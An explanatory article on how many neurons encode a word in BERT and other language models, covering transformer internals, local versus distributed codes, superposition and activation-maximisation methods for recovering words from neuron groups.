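# How Many Neurons Encode a Word in a Language Model

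## Words, neurons and embeddings inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict missing or upcoming words. It represents words internally as long lists of numbers, and researchers call many of these numbers "neurons", by loose analogy with the brain. A word might have its own neuron, or it might exist only as a pattern across hundreds of neurons that also serve other words. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2023) gives a tentative estimate of about 250 to 450 neurons per word for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The meaning of this estimate is open to dispute, partly because "encode" is vague and partly because "neuron" has several technical senses, which give different counts even for the same model.

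### From text to vectors

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, the units in the model's fixed vocabulary. A token may be a whole word or a piece of one. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) describes the most widely used scheme, which keeps frequent words intact and splits rare ones. BERT's scheme, WordPiece, has much the same effect. Hugging Face's guide *Tokenization algorithms* gives the example of "annoyingly", which may become "annoying" and "ly" or else "annoy", "ing" and "ly", depending on the vocabulary. The "words" in experiments on BERT are therefore usually entries in its vocabulary, which lacks many ordinary English words.

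The common version of the model, BERT-base, has 30,522 tokens in its vocabulary. At the input, each token is a one-hot vector, a list of 30,522 numbers that are all zero except for a 1 in that token's place. Multiplying this vector by a table of learned numbers picks out one row of 768 numbers, which is the token's embedding. The table holds about 23 million of the model's roughly 110 million learned numbers.

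BERT adds two more vectors of the same length to the token's embedding. One depends on the token's position in the text. The other depends on whether the token belongs to the first or second of two text segments, because Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, designed the model to handle pairs of sentences. BERT also puts a special marker at the start of every input and another at the end of each segment. The single-word input "sofa" therefore has three positions, with "sofa" in the middle, and each position starts with a vector of 768 numbers.

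### One word through one layer

BERT is a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and BERT-base has 12 layers. Each layer takes in one vector of 768 numbers per position and returns another of the same length. As an example, we consider only the vector at "sofa" in the input "she sat on the sofa".

The first part of the layer, attention, moves information between positions. For the position of "sofa", it computes weights over all the positions in the input, takes a weighted mixture of vectors derived from them, and produces a new vector of 768 numbers. BERT-base does this with 12 attention heads in parallel, each with its own weights. In BERT the mixture can include words on both sides, whereas in GPT-type models it excludes words to the right. The layer then adds the attention result to the vector that was already at "sofa" and normalises the sum by subtracting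 the average of the 768 numbers, dividing by their standard deviation, and applying a learned scale and shift to each number.

Next comes the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which handles every position separately and in the same way. If x is the vector at "sofa" after the first normalisation, the MLP computes

h = g(xW₁ + b₁)

m = hW₂ + b₂

The first line computes 3,072 weighted sums of the 768 numbers in x and applies a nonlinear function g to each. In BERT, g is GELU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. The second line compresses the 3,072 results into 768 numbers. W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are learned and do not change while the model runs. The layer then adds m to x, normalises once more, and passes the result to the next layer.

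Each layer adds its output to the vector at "sofa" instead of replacing it, so the vector is a running sum. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream and treat it as the channel through which all layers pass information to one another. Their description fits GPT-type models best. BERT follows an older design, which Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) set out step by step in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*. This design normalises the sum itself after every addition, so BERT rescales its residual stream twice per layer. The newer design normalises only the copy that goes into attention or the MLP and leaves the sum unchanged.

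In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied how attention and the MLP combine the pieces of a split word. They took English words that Llama 2 7B has as single tokens and split them artificially. The model reassembled "poor" well from "po" and "or", but not "error" from "err" and "or". They then ran the model on the pieces of "error", but replaced the second layer's attention output at "or" with the one from the run on "poor". Across about 6,400 such pairs, this swap moved the vector late in the network slightly more than half of the way to the vector for the other word. For pairs that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food", swapping the attention output moved the vector only 1% of the way, while swapping the MLP's output in the same layer moved it 53%. So attention brings a signal from the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the current piece.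 Eleven other models showed the same two stages, though some needed more layers to finish.

Words that are split into pieces complicate neuron counts because the embedding table has no entry for the whole word. The model assembles the word's representation over several layers, at the position of the last piece. Baeumel and colleagues avoided this problem by using single vocabulary items and running each through BERT on its own.

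### Three things called a neuron

The walk through the layer passed three different sets of numbers, and the literature uses "neuron" for all of them.

| What "neuron" can refer to | Where it is | How many in BERT-base, per token position | Privileged basis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP activation | one entry of h, just after the nonlinear function | 3,072 per layer, 36,864 in all | yes |
| MLP output coordinate | one entry of m, before the layer adds it to the stream | 768 per layer, 9,216 in all | no |
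| Residual stream coordinate | one entry of the running sum | 768, the same axes at every layer | no, with some exceptions in practice |

The sizes are those in Hugging Face's *BERT*, the documentation for the software version of the model; the totals follow by multiplying by 12.

MLP activations are neurons in the strict sense because each is a unit that applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs, which is how textbooks define an artificial neuron. Baeumel and colleagues used the second sense in their BERT experiment. They measured the output of the last dense layer in each of the model's 12 layers, before the final normalisation, which gave them 9,216 candidate neurons at the word's position.

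Hidden units and MLP output coordinates do not correspond one to one. Each output coordinate is a weighted sum of all 3,072 hidden-unit activations in its layer. Each hidden unit has a fixed vector of 768 numbers (its row in W₂) and, when active, adds a multiple of that vector to the output, so one active unit typically shifts all 768 output coordinates. If a single hidden unit stood for "sofa" and nothing else, someone who looked only at the output coordinates would see hundreds of "neurons" respond to the word and might conclude that the model spreads "sofa" over hundreds of neurons. The difference is large in practice too. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) needed about 100 times fewer MLP activations than MLP output coordinates on a grammar task in a much larger model.

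### Privileged bases

The last column of the table explains why some senses are better units for counting than others. A vector of 768 numbers is a point in a 768-dimensional space, and each number is the point's position along one axis. Single axes are worth looking at only if something in the network treats them differently from other directions.

Nothing obvious makes the individual coordinates of a word embedding meaningful. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that multiplying all the embeddings by an invertible matrix, and the weights that follow by its inverse, can change every coordinate without changing what the model does. If coordinate 225 meant something before the change, it probably means something else afterward, or nothing. The meaningful directions are still in the space, but there is no reason to expect them to lie along the axes.

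An elementwise nonlinear function, which acts on each number separately, removes this freedom. For example, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0). ReLU leaves that unchanged because it contains no negative numbers, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The results differ because ReLU works along the axes and the rotation moved the vector relative to them. BERT's MLPs use GELU, which is smoother but also acts on each number separately, so rotating their activations would generally change what the network computes. These activations therefore have a privileged basis, which is a set of axes that the network's operations single out.

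A privileged basis encourages meaningful features to align with single neurons during training, but Elhage and colleagues stress that they often do not. They regard such a basis as the minimum condition for asking what a single neuron means, and they normally reserve the word "neuron" for its axes. By that usage, the 9,216 "neurons" of the BERT experiment are not neurons. The distinction matters because a count of coordinates along arbitrary axes depends partly on how the axes are oriented.

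In trained transformers, some coordinates of the residual stream stand out, although in theory its axes are arbitrary and none should. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates, and found that 20 to 60 of the coordinates reached extreme values in a typical layer. They then trained versions in which a fixed random rotation separated the residual stream from the computation inside the layers. These models performed as well as the original, and the extreme coordinates disappeared from the stream. Elhage and colleagues tentatively attribute the outliers to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts the size of its updates for each weight separately and so favours the axes in which the weights are stored. If they are right, the outliers are a side effect of training, and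 a large value on such a coordinate is weak evidence that the coordinate represents anything.

BERT adds a small wrinkle of its own. Its normalisation applies a separate learned scale to each coordinate of the running sum, so even on paper its axes are not perfectly interchangeable. But this is a much weaker pull than a nonlinear function on every number. (When the same three researchers removed the axis-dependent parts of normalisation from their model, the outliers stayed.)

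### Measuring whether two vectors are close

To say that a vector resembles a word, one needs a measure of resemblance, and the usual choice is cosine similarity. It is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the top is 12 + 12 = 24 and both vectors have length 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. The similarity depends only on direction, so it is exactly 1 between u and (6, 8), which points the same way but is twice as long. It is 0 between u and (−4, 3), which are at a right angle, and −1 between u and (−3, −4), which point in opposite directions.

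A similarity of 0.3 can be high in 768 dimensions, though it would look poor in two, so it should be compared with other similarities in the same space. Baeumel and colleagues make this comparison for the word "sofa" in BERT's embeddings. Its similarity is 0.67 to "couch", a near-synonym, 0.33 to "pillows", a related thing, and 0.15 to "unit", which has little to do with sofas. Only about 100 of some 30,000 vocabulary items score above 0.3, and roughly half fall between 0.1 and 0.2.

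A similarity of 0.15 is ordinary between "sofa" and another BERT embedding, but it would be very unlikely between two random vectors. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have a similarity close to zero, with a typical deviation of only about 0.04. BERT's embeddings evidently share a common direction, which makes any two of them slightly similar. A similarity of 0.15 between two word embeddings is therefore almost no evidence that the words are related in meaning, whereas 0.3 puts a word among roughly the closest one per cent. These figures come from one word, and other words may have more or fewer close neighbours.

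The same similarity score can mean different things in different vector spaces. In the late layers of Llama 2 7B, Busigin and Pinter count the split word "error" as a failure at a similarity of 0.48 to the intact word. In BERT's embedding table, that score would suggest two closely related words.

### Gradient ascent

The BERT experiment also depends on gradient ascent, a procedure that can be used to search for an input that makes a neuron as active as possible. It starts by computing the gradient, which lists, for each number in the input, how fast the neuron's activation would rise if that number went up slightly. It then moves the input a small step in the direction of the gradient, computes the gradient at the new point, and repeats. Each step replaces the input x with x + η∇a(x), where a(x) is the activation, ∇a(x) is its gradient and η is the step size, or learning rate.

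If a neuron's activation were 3x₁ − x₂, the gradient would be (3, −1) everywhere. With a step size of 0.1, the first step from (0, 0) would lead to (0.3, −0.1) and raise the activation from 0 to 1. In a 12-layer network the gradient changes from point to point, and the search may stop at a local peak that is not the highest.

The search uses this calculation to change the input while the weights stay fixed, whereas training takes the input as given and changes the weights in the direction that lowers the prediction error. Because the input has to change in small steps, the search can't move from token to token. There is no token a small step from "sofa" towards "couch", for example. The search has to work on vectors instead, and it can end at a point that is not the embedding of any word.

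## Local and distributed codes, and what "how many neurons" can mean

Whether to search for one neuron or several hundred depends on how the network encodes words. In a local code, each word has its own neuron, which is active only for that word. In a distributed code, each word is a pattern of activity over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in the patterns of many words. Both definitions go back to *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986).

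### Eight words in eight neurons, or in three

Take eight short words, and suppose that a neuron can only be on (1) or off (0).

| Word | Local code, eight neurons | Distributed code, three neurons |
|---|---|---|
| pit | 10000000 | 000 |
| pin | 01000000 | 001 |
| pat | 00100000 | 010 |
| pan | 00010000 | 011 |
| bit | 00001000 | 100 |
| bin | 00000100 | 101 |
| bat | 00000010 | 110 |
| ban | 00000001 | 111 |

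Three neurons are enough for the distributed code because three on/off neurons have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns. The left neuron is on for words that begin with b, the middle one for words that contain an a, and the right one for words that end in n. Identifying the word requires reading all three.

The "begins with b" neuron is specific to an initial letter but not to any one word. Plaut and McClelland (2010) argue in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* that a code is local or distributed only relative to a chosen set of things. Their example is a classic model of reading with a layer of letter neurons and a layer of word neurons. The letter layer is local for letters and distributed for words.

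"Distributed" also covers two separate properties, many neurons per word and many words per neuron. Suppose a network had 24 neurons for the eight words, with three that respond only to "pit", three that respond only to "pin", and so on. Each word would have several neurons, but no neuron would respond to more than one word. *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?* (Bowers, Vankov and colleagues, 2015) uses separate terms for the two properties. A code is sparse if each input activates a small share of the neurons, and a neuron is selective if few inputs activate it. A code can be sparse even if each of its neurons responds to many inputs.

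The estimate of 250 to 450 neurons for BERT is per word. It does not give the number of words per neuron, but the two averages are related. If W words use an average of u neurons each, and N neurons serve an average of w words each, then W × u = N × w, because both sides count the same word–neuron pairs. If an estimate in the hundreds held for the whole vocabulary, words would therefore have to share many neurons. For example, if each of BERT's 30,522 tokens used 300 of the 9,216 MLP output coordinates, the average coordinate would serve about 990 tokens.

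### Capacity leaves the number open

A local code for 30,522 tokens needs 30,522 neurons. BERT-base has 36,864 MLP activations per position, so a local code would fit there, but it would use more than four fifths of them. It would not fit into the 9,216 output coordinates.

At the other extreme, 15 on/off neurons have 32,768 patterns, enough to give every token its own. Between these extremes, a network could, for example, give each token its own pair of neurons. The 768 coordinates of a single vector form 294,528 pairs (768 × 767 / 2), nearly ten for every token, and about 75 million triples. A pair code would be extremely sparse, with two of 768 neurons active for each token.

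Real activations vary in strength rather than being on/off, which loosens the limits further. In principle, one neuron with 30,522 distinguishable levels of activity could encode the whole vocabulary. Hinton and colleagues rule out such solutions in a footnote, because a unit with unlimited precision could hold an infinite amount of information.

So capacity alone allows almost any answer. The rest of the network narrows the range, because later neurons have to be able to use the code. Hinton and colleagues illustrate this with three-letter strings made of w or l, then i or e, then g or f. Only "wig" and "leg" are English words. Suppose that there is one neuron per letter, and that a later neuron should fire for words only. It adds up the weights of the letters present and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold T. Writing each letter for its weight, the neuron fires for both words only if

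w + i + g > T and l + e + g > T.

It stays silent for "weg" and "lig" only if

w + e + g ≤ T and l + i + g ≤ T.

Adding the first two conditions gives w + l + i + e + 2g > 2T, but adding the other two gives w + l + i + e + 2g ≤ 2T, so no weights satisfy all four conditions. A single later neuron therefore cannot tell words from non-words, although each string has a distinct pattern over the letter neurons. Two extra neurons, for the combinations "wi" and "le", solve the problem.

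The same chapter also calculates how much sharing a network can afford. Imagine a middle layer in which each neuron responds to a set of w words and supports every feature of meaning that any of these words has. Each word activates u such neurons, and a feature switches on only if all u of them support it. If a share p of all words has a certain feature, the chance that the feature switches on for a word that lacks it is

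f = [1 − (1 − p)^(w−1)]^u

The term (1 − p)^(w−1) is the chance that none of the other words in a neuron's set has the feature. The bracket is the chance that one neuron wrongly supports the feature, and it is raised to the power u because an error requires all the active neurons to wrongly support it. With p = 0.01 and 100 words per neuron, a single neuron is wrong 63% of the time, but ten neurons are all wrong only about 1% of the time, and twenty about 0.01%. At twenty neurons per word, the bookkeeping rule gives 200 neurons for a vocabulary of 1,000 words, a fifth of what a local code needs. Vocabulary size does not appear in the formula, so in this model the number of neurons per word depends on how many words share a neuron and what error rate is acceptable.

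### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A neuron can respond to many words without being hard to interpret. The "begins with b" neuron responds to four words that share an obvious property. A polysemantic neuron, by contrast, responds to several things that seem unrelated, such as poetry and dice. Researchers have found many such neurons in image and language models.

Superposition is one explanation for polysemantic neurons. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions by giving the features directions that overlap slightly. A feature here is any property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of the word "sofa". A 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 directions at exact right angles to each other, but for vastly more at nearly right angles. Because the directions overlap, each active feature also produces a weak signal along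 the directions of others. This interference does little harm as long as few features are active at once. If there are more features than neurons, some neurons have to respond to more than one feature, which makes them polysemantic.

The reverse does not hold, because neurons can look polysemantic even when the network has enough dimensions to give each feature its own. Suppose a network has two neurons and only two features, "sofa" and "Tuesday", and represents "sofa" by the activity (1, 1) and "Tuesday" by (1, −1). The first neuron rises for both words, and the second rises for "sofa" and falls for "Tuesday", so both look polysemantic. But the two directions are at a right angle, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give each feature its own axis.

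Arithmetic can have a similar effect. A small network can multiply two numbers x and y by using the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

and approximating each square with a few neurons. A neuron that helps with the first square is active when x is large and also when y is large. Someone who varied one input at a time might conclude that it responds to two unrelated things, although it simply follows their sum. Some neurons may look polysemantic only because they track a quantity that the observer has not thought of.

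A third possibility is a code like the three-neuron one in the table. Each word is a combination of three choices, and each choice has its own neuron. The code can therefore represent more words than it has neurons without giving each word a separate, slightly overlapping direction. If the choices were arbitrary instead of being about letters, every neuron would respond to unrelated words.

If the features are merely rotated relative to the neurons, a better set of axes can reduce the count for a word to one. Under superposition, no set of axes can do this for all features at once, because there are more features than axes.

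### The dispute over local codes

Hinton and colleagues favoured distributed codes and supported their argument with a small simulation. They trained a network to map 20 three-letter strings to "meanings", which were random patterns over 30 units. The network had a layer of 20 neurons between input and output, exactly enough for a local code. Training produced a distributed code instead, and the network gave the right meaning 99.9% of the time.

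They then removed single neurons from the middle layer. Each removal typically caused slightly more errors across several words, whereas with a local code it would have wiped out one word. In 10,000 tests with a neuron missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of them it produced exactly the meaning of some other word. In another test, they added noise to the connections, which cut accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%. When they retrained the network on all but a few words, it got better at the omitted words too, which would not happen if each word had its own neuron.

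More than two decades later, Bowers (2009), in *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells*, challenged the consensus in favor of distributed codes. A "grandmother cell" is a hypothetical neuron that stands for one person or object, such as one's grandmother. Bowers, a psychologist, argued that recordings of very selective neurons in brains fit local codes well. He accepted that a neuron may respond to several things, but held that the code is still local if the neuron stands for only one of them. A neuron for "blue" might become partly active at the sight of "blur" because the words look alike, and still stand only for "blue". In a later blog post, *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, he quoted his 2009 paper to stress that the theory covers only familiar items, not novel words.

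Plaut and McClelland replied that Bowers had never defined "codes for". They suggested he must mean where the network stores its knowledge of a word, which is in the connections. In the reading model with word neurons, removing the neuron for "time" means the model no longer recognizes "time" as a word. But recordings show only activity, and knowledge stored locally can produce activity in many neurons, because similar words partly activate each other's neurons.

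They also doubted that any recording could show that a neuron responds to only one thing. One study Bowers cited found a single neuron out of 850 that responded strongly to one of 27 faces, but nobody knows how it would have responded to other faces. Another group estimated that a familiar object activates about two in every thousand neurons in the human medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. The region has about a billion neurons, so each object would activate about two million of them. The same group concluded that each neuron may respond to between 50 and 150 objects.

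Plaut and McClelland thought the deepest problem was the phrase "one thing". A slice of toast that Bowers ate one morning was new to him, so he can't already have had a neuron for that slice. A neuron for toast in general could not distinguish between kinds of toast, and sometimes the differences matter. If he recognised the slice using many neurons for earlier slices, the code was distributed.

This objection has less force for a language model, whose tokenizer supplies a fixed list of items to count, but it applies again once those items appear in context. Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, point out that "game" gets different vectors inside a language model depending on whether the preceding text is about sports or poaching. The network may therefore represent this single vocabulary item as two things. Baeumel and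 colleagues avoided the issue by giving BERT each word without context.

Bowers had presented dense codes made of uninterpretable neurons as a core claim of his opponents, citing the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky among others. Plaut and McClelland denied this, and read Smolensky as saying that it does not matter to the theory whether single neurons are interpretable. They argued that training determines how sparse and selective a code becomes. They expected denser codes where similar inputs call for similar outputs, and sparser ones for arbitrary tasks such as recognising words. Nastase and colleagues, who defend the distributed view for both brains and language models, likewise describe units with graded and mixed responses, and do not propose a number of units per word. The two sides were therefore closer on this point than they sounded, and the open question was an empirical one about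 when networks learn selective neurons.

### Holding several words at once

One candidate condition is the need to keep several words active together. In the three-neuron code above, "pin" is 001 and "bat" is 110. If both are active at once, all three neurons are on, which is also the pattern for "ban" alone and for "pit" and "ban" together. This ambiguity is known as the superposition catastrophe. It is different from superposition in the sense used above, which concerns the number of features a network has directions for. A local code avoids the ambiguity. The University of Bristol's announcement of the research includes the example of separate units for Rachel, Monica and Joey, which can all be on without confusion about who is meant.

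*Neural networks learn highly selective representations in order to overcome the superposition catastrophe* (Bowers, Vankov and colleagues, 2014) tested whether networks learn this solution in training. A doctoral thesis from the same university, *Selectivity in Neural Networks* (Martin, 2021), describes the design in detail. The networks were recurrent, meaning that their hidden neurons received their own earlier activity as input and could carry information from one word to the next. Each network had 200 hidden neurons and received lists of one, three, five or seven three-letter words, one word at a time. After the last word, it had to activate the output units for all the words on the list at once. A hidden neuron counted as local for a word if its activation, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by more than 0.5 between that word and every other word.

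With a vocabulary of 30 words, every network learned the task perfectly. The networks developed more local neurons when the lists were longer and when the input patterns of different words overlapped more. In the hardest condition, lists of seven words with heavily overlapping inputs, an average of 21 of the 30 words had a local neuron.

With 300 words, there were more words than hidden neurons, and the word neurons disappeared. Neurons for single letters took their place. Networks trained on one word at a time had none, those trained on lists of three had six on average, and those trained on lists of five or seven had 28. (Performance suffered at the long end: final accuracy was 80% on lists of five and only 20% on lists of seven.)

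Martin could not replicate the main result. In his networks, a greater risk of ambiguity did not lead to more highly selective neurons. This makes it doubtful that the pressure to hold several words generally produces local codes, though the original simulations are still examples of small networks that learned them. Neither result necessarily applies to BERT, because these networks had to represent a whole list of words in one set of neurons, while BERT has a separate vector for each position in the text. BERT's vocabulary is also larger than its 9,216 MLP output coordinates, and in the 2014 simulations the word neurons disappeared once the words outnumbered the hidden neurons.

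### Recover, identify, control

"How many neurons encode a word?" can stand for at least three questions, each with its own kind of experiment:

- **Recover:** how many neurons must a group contain for gradient ascent on the input to lead back to the word?
- **Identify:** how many neurons must one read to tell that the word is present?
- **Control:** how many neurons must one change to alter what the model does with the word?

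In the three-neuron code, identifying "pit" among the eight words takes all three neurons, since any two leave two candidates. Controlling the word can take just one, because switching on the "begins with b" neuron turns "pit" into "bit".

A redundant code reverses the order. Suppose that 300 neurons all respond to "sofa" and to no other word, and that later layers need only one of them to recognise it. Reading any one neuron is enough to identify the word, but removing the word from the model would require silencing all 300. The number needed to recover the word by gradient ascent is harder to predict. One neuron might be enough, but the search can move to vectors that aren't words, and a neuron that responds to no word except "sofa" may respond even more strongly to one of those vectors. The search would then need more neurons to reach "sofa", or might never reach it. Depending on the experiment,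 a researcher could correctly report either 1 or 300 for the same network.

The network that Bowers and colleagues studied in 2015 shows such a split for letters. It also had 200 hidden neurons, and it had learned to repeat, in order, lists of words drawn from a vocabulary of 300. A typical word drove about 28 of the hidden neurons (14%) above half of their maximum activation. Even so, 23 of the 30 letters each had at least one neuron that was somewhat selective for it. The researchers removed these selective neurons one at a time and tested the network on single words.

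One neuron distinguished words with the vowel "i" from all other words almost perfectly, with a selectivity of 0.99 out of 1, yet removing it caused no errors on words with "i". Another neuron had a selectivity of only 0.42 for the same letter, but without it the network failed on every word that contained "i". Bowers and colleagues suggest that the less selective neuron may have compensated for the loss of the other. This cannot explain the result for "x", because the only neuron selective for that letter was also dispensable. They think the network had probably learned a distributed code for "x" alongside the local one.

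## Searching for the input that most excites a neuron or a group

To recover a word from a group of neurons, researchers have to work backwards from activity to input. A network usually has no computable inverse, so they use gradient ascent to adjust the input until the chosen neurons are as active as possible. This method, called activation maximisation, was first used to produce pictures of what neurons in image networks respond to, and it proved much harder to use on text.

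### One neuron or the average of a group

For a single neuron i, the search is for

x* = arg max aᵢ(x), subject to |x| = ρ

Here aᵢ(x) is the neuron's activation on the input x, and "arg max" means the input at which the activation is highest. The condition fixes the length of x at ρ because the activation may otherwise have no maximum. For example, if a neuron's activation is 3x₁ − x₂, doubling the input doubles the activation, so it can grow without limit. Among inputs of length 1, the activation is highest at (0.95, −0.32), where it is 3.16.

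In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the method in this form and named it. Later versions often drop the length condition from the formula, as the survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) does.

For a group of k neurons, Baeumel and colleagues maximised the average activation:

x* = arg max [a₁(x) + a₂(x) + … + aₖ(x)] / k

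The best input for a group is a compromise, so it may excite none of the group's neurons very strongly and may look quite unlike the best input for any of them. Suppose a second neuron has activation −x₁ + 3x₂. The average of the two is x₁ + x₂, which is highest at (0.71, 0.71) among inputs of length 1. Both neurons then have an activation of 1.41, less than half of what either could reach alone. The best input for the first neuron gives the second an activation of −1.90.

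The average also doesn't show how activity is distributed across the group. Two neurons at 5 have the same average as one at 10 and one at 0. In a large group, a few neurons with a wide range of activation could therefore largely determine which input the search finds, while others contribute little.

### Pictures of what neurons respond to

A simpler way to learn what a neuron responds to is to find the images in a dataset that activate it most. Erhan and colleagues pointed out that this doesn't determine how many images to keep, and that it is hard to see which part of an image matters. They instead started from random pixels and ran gradient ascent until the activation stopped rising much. After every step, they rescaled the image to the average norm of the training images.

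They tried it on small networks trained on handwritten digits or 12-by-12-pixel photo patches. For neurons in the third layer, they ran the search from nine random starting images, and most runs ended at roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, because such a neuron's activation could easily have many separate peaks. Each pattern also mostly activated its own neuron rather than the others.

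Plain gradient ascent gives worse pictures in larger networks. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) found that in GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, it produces images full of noise, which activates the neuron strongly but resembles nothing in a photograph. They considered this noise closely related to adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that fool a network. Part of the cause seems to be that some layers skip pixels, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, but they did not think this was the full explanation.

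Their remedy was regularisation, which restricts the search so that it favours natural inputs. The search can penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or require that the image still activate the neuron after small shifts and rotations. It can also use a second network that has learned what natural images look like. Stronger restrictions give more realistic images, but they make it harder to tell which parts of an image come from the neuron and which from the restriction. The strongest restriction allows only real photographs, which reduces the search to looking through a dataset.

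Olah and colleagues also optimised images for two neurons together. When they added a neuron for black-and-white images to a neuron for mosaics, they got a black-and-white mosaic. They treated any combination of neurons as a direction in the space of all activations, so the average of a group of k neurons is also a direction, with equal weight on each neuron's axis. Random directions often gave interpretable images too, though less often than single neurons did. They said they had almost no idea how to select meaningful directions, and noted that hundreds of directions interact in a real network. Sensible images from pairs of neurons are therefore little evidence about what optimising for a group of 300 would produce.

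Researchers still use activation maximisation on images. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, applied it to three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, and again had to restrict fine-grained noise.

### Between two words

Any grid of pixel values is an image, so every step of the search produces something one can look at, but this isn't true of text. *What does BERT dream of?* (Bäuerle and Wexler, 2020) gives the example of a pixel that changes gradually from green to red, whereas nothing between the words "green" and "red" makes sense.

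Closeness to a word can be misleading for vectors that lie between words. BERT's embeddings of "sofa" and "unit" have a similarity of 0.15. If they were equally long, the point halfway between them would have a similarity of 0.76 to both. That is higher than the 0.67 between "sofa" and "couch", even though "sofa" and "unit" have little to do with each other.

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) made an early attempt at this problem in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*. They used Imaginet, a small model trained on about 566,000 image captions. One of its two recurrent networks predicts the next word of a caption, and the other predicts visual features of the image.

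The most direct approach is to apply unrestricted gradient ascent to the embeddings, as if they were pixels. In Poerner and colleagues' experiments, the resulting vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the nearest real word, an angle of about 76 degrees. The vectors themselves activated the neurons well, but when each was replaced with its nearest word, the resulting phrases activated the neurons less strongly than phrases from the caption corpus did.

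### A relaxed choice among words

Another approach is to search over mixtures of words. If the entries of a one-hot vector can take any value, the vector becomes a list of weights, one for each word in the vocabulary, and the network receives the weighted sum of the embeddings. The search can then change the weights in small steps.

The weights need some restriction, because otherwise they can become very large or negative. With enough different embeddings in the table, an unrestricted mixture can equal any vector, so the search can reach the same vectors as free ascent. Baeumel and colleagues used an unrestricted mixture in BERT. The search still takes a different path from free ascent, because each step adds multiples of real embeddings and so moves faster along directions that many embeddings share.

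Poerner and colleagues first tried the softmax function, which makes all the weights positive and scales them to sum to 1. That still allows a blend of thousands of words with a tiny weight each, which is unlike anything the model saw in training. They therefore used the Gumbel-softmax trick, which pushes the mixture towards a single word:

p = softmax[(log q + g) / τ]

Here q is the list of softmax weights, p is the list of weights the network receives, and τ is the temperature. The vector g contains a random number for each word, computed as −log(−log u), where u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

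Without the noise, a temperature of 1 would leave three words with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 unchanged. A temperature of 10 would nearly even out the weights, to 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, and a temperature of 0.1 would give the first word 99.4% of the weight. The search starts at a high temperature, where it can explore blends of words, and lowers it slowly until almost all the weight is on one word. The noise keeps the search from always favouring the same candidate. It is distributed so that each word gets the largest weight with a probability equal to its weight in q, so the second word would lead in 30% of draws.

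With this trick, the search found phrases that activated the neurons significantly more than the best phrases in the corpus. For the output unit that predicts "race", the best corpus phrase was "finish line at a horse", with an activation of 9.45. The search found "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they" (the misspelling is in the model's dictionary), which had an activation of 13.32 and includes motorbike racing as well. The phrase is barely English, but readers can still tell from it what the unit responds to.

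Poerner and colleagues also optimised text for groups of neurons. Single neurons inside the recurrent networks were too easy a target, since their activation cannot exceed 1 and easily gets close to it. Earlier work had also suggested that such networks spread information over many neurons. So they recorded the neurons' activity on phrases from the corpus and clustered neurons whose activity was correlated, assigning each neuron to exactly one group. They compared clusters by their least correlated pair of neurons, which keeps out neurons that resemble only one member of a group. Then they maximised the average activation of each group, and Gumbel-softmax again found text that produced higher activation than phrases from the corpus.

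These groups reflect what neurons have in common across many phrases. Baeumel and colleagues instead grouped the neurons most active for each word, so one neuron could belong to many groups. Poerner and colleagues used their groups to compare search methods and did not ask how many neurons are needed to encode a word.

### Why the trick failed on BERT

Bäuerle and Wexler applied Gumbel-softmax to BERT, starting each search from one of the ten sentences in a corpus that activated the target neuron most. The search could change anything from one word to the whole sentence, so it should have been able to improve on its starting point. Sometimes it did, raising one neuron's activation from 0.044 to 0.057, but it often ended with a lower activation than it started with, even when it had only one word to change.

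They found two likely causes. In one run, they tested every vocabulary item in the open position and found that "hands" activated the neuron most. But a word that activates a neuron strongly on its own can add little to a blend, and the search had given "hands" a very low weight while it was still blending words. As the temperature fell, the search could not return to "hands". The final candidates were the word pieces "pile", "gas" and "gles", none of which activated the neuron much.

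The other cause is how specific a neuron can be. One neuron responded strongly to "for", but much less to the words nearest to "for" in embedding space. If a peak is that narrow, the gradient elsewhere contains almost no information about it. A neuron that came close to a local code for a word might therefore be among the hardest to trace back to that word by gradient ascent.

The same search worked much better with a different goal. Bäuerle and Wexler ran a sentence through BERT and saved the activations of a whole layer. Then they started from a random sentence of the same length and searched for an input that would reproduce those activations. For early layers, this recovered much of the original sentence. For later layers, the search replaced some words with related ones, such as "duties" with "interests" and "sites" with "venues".

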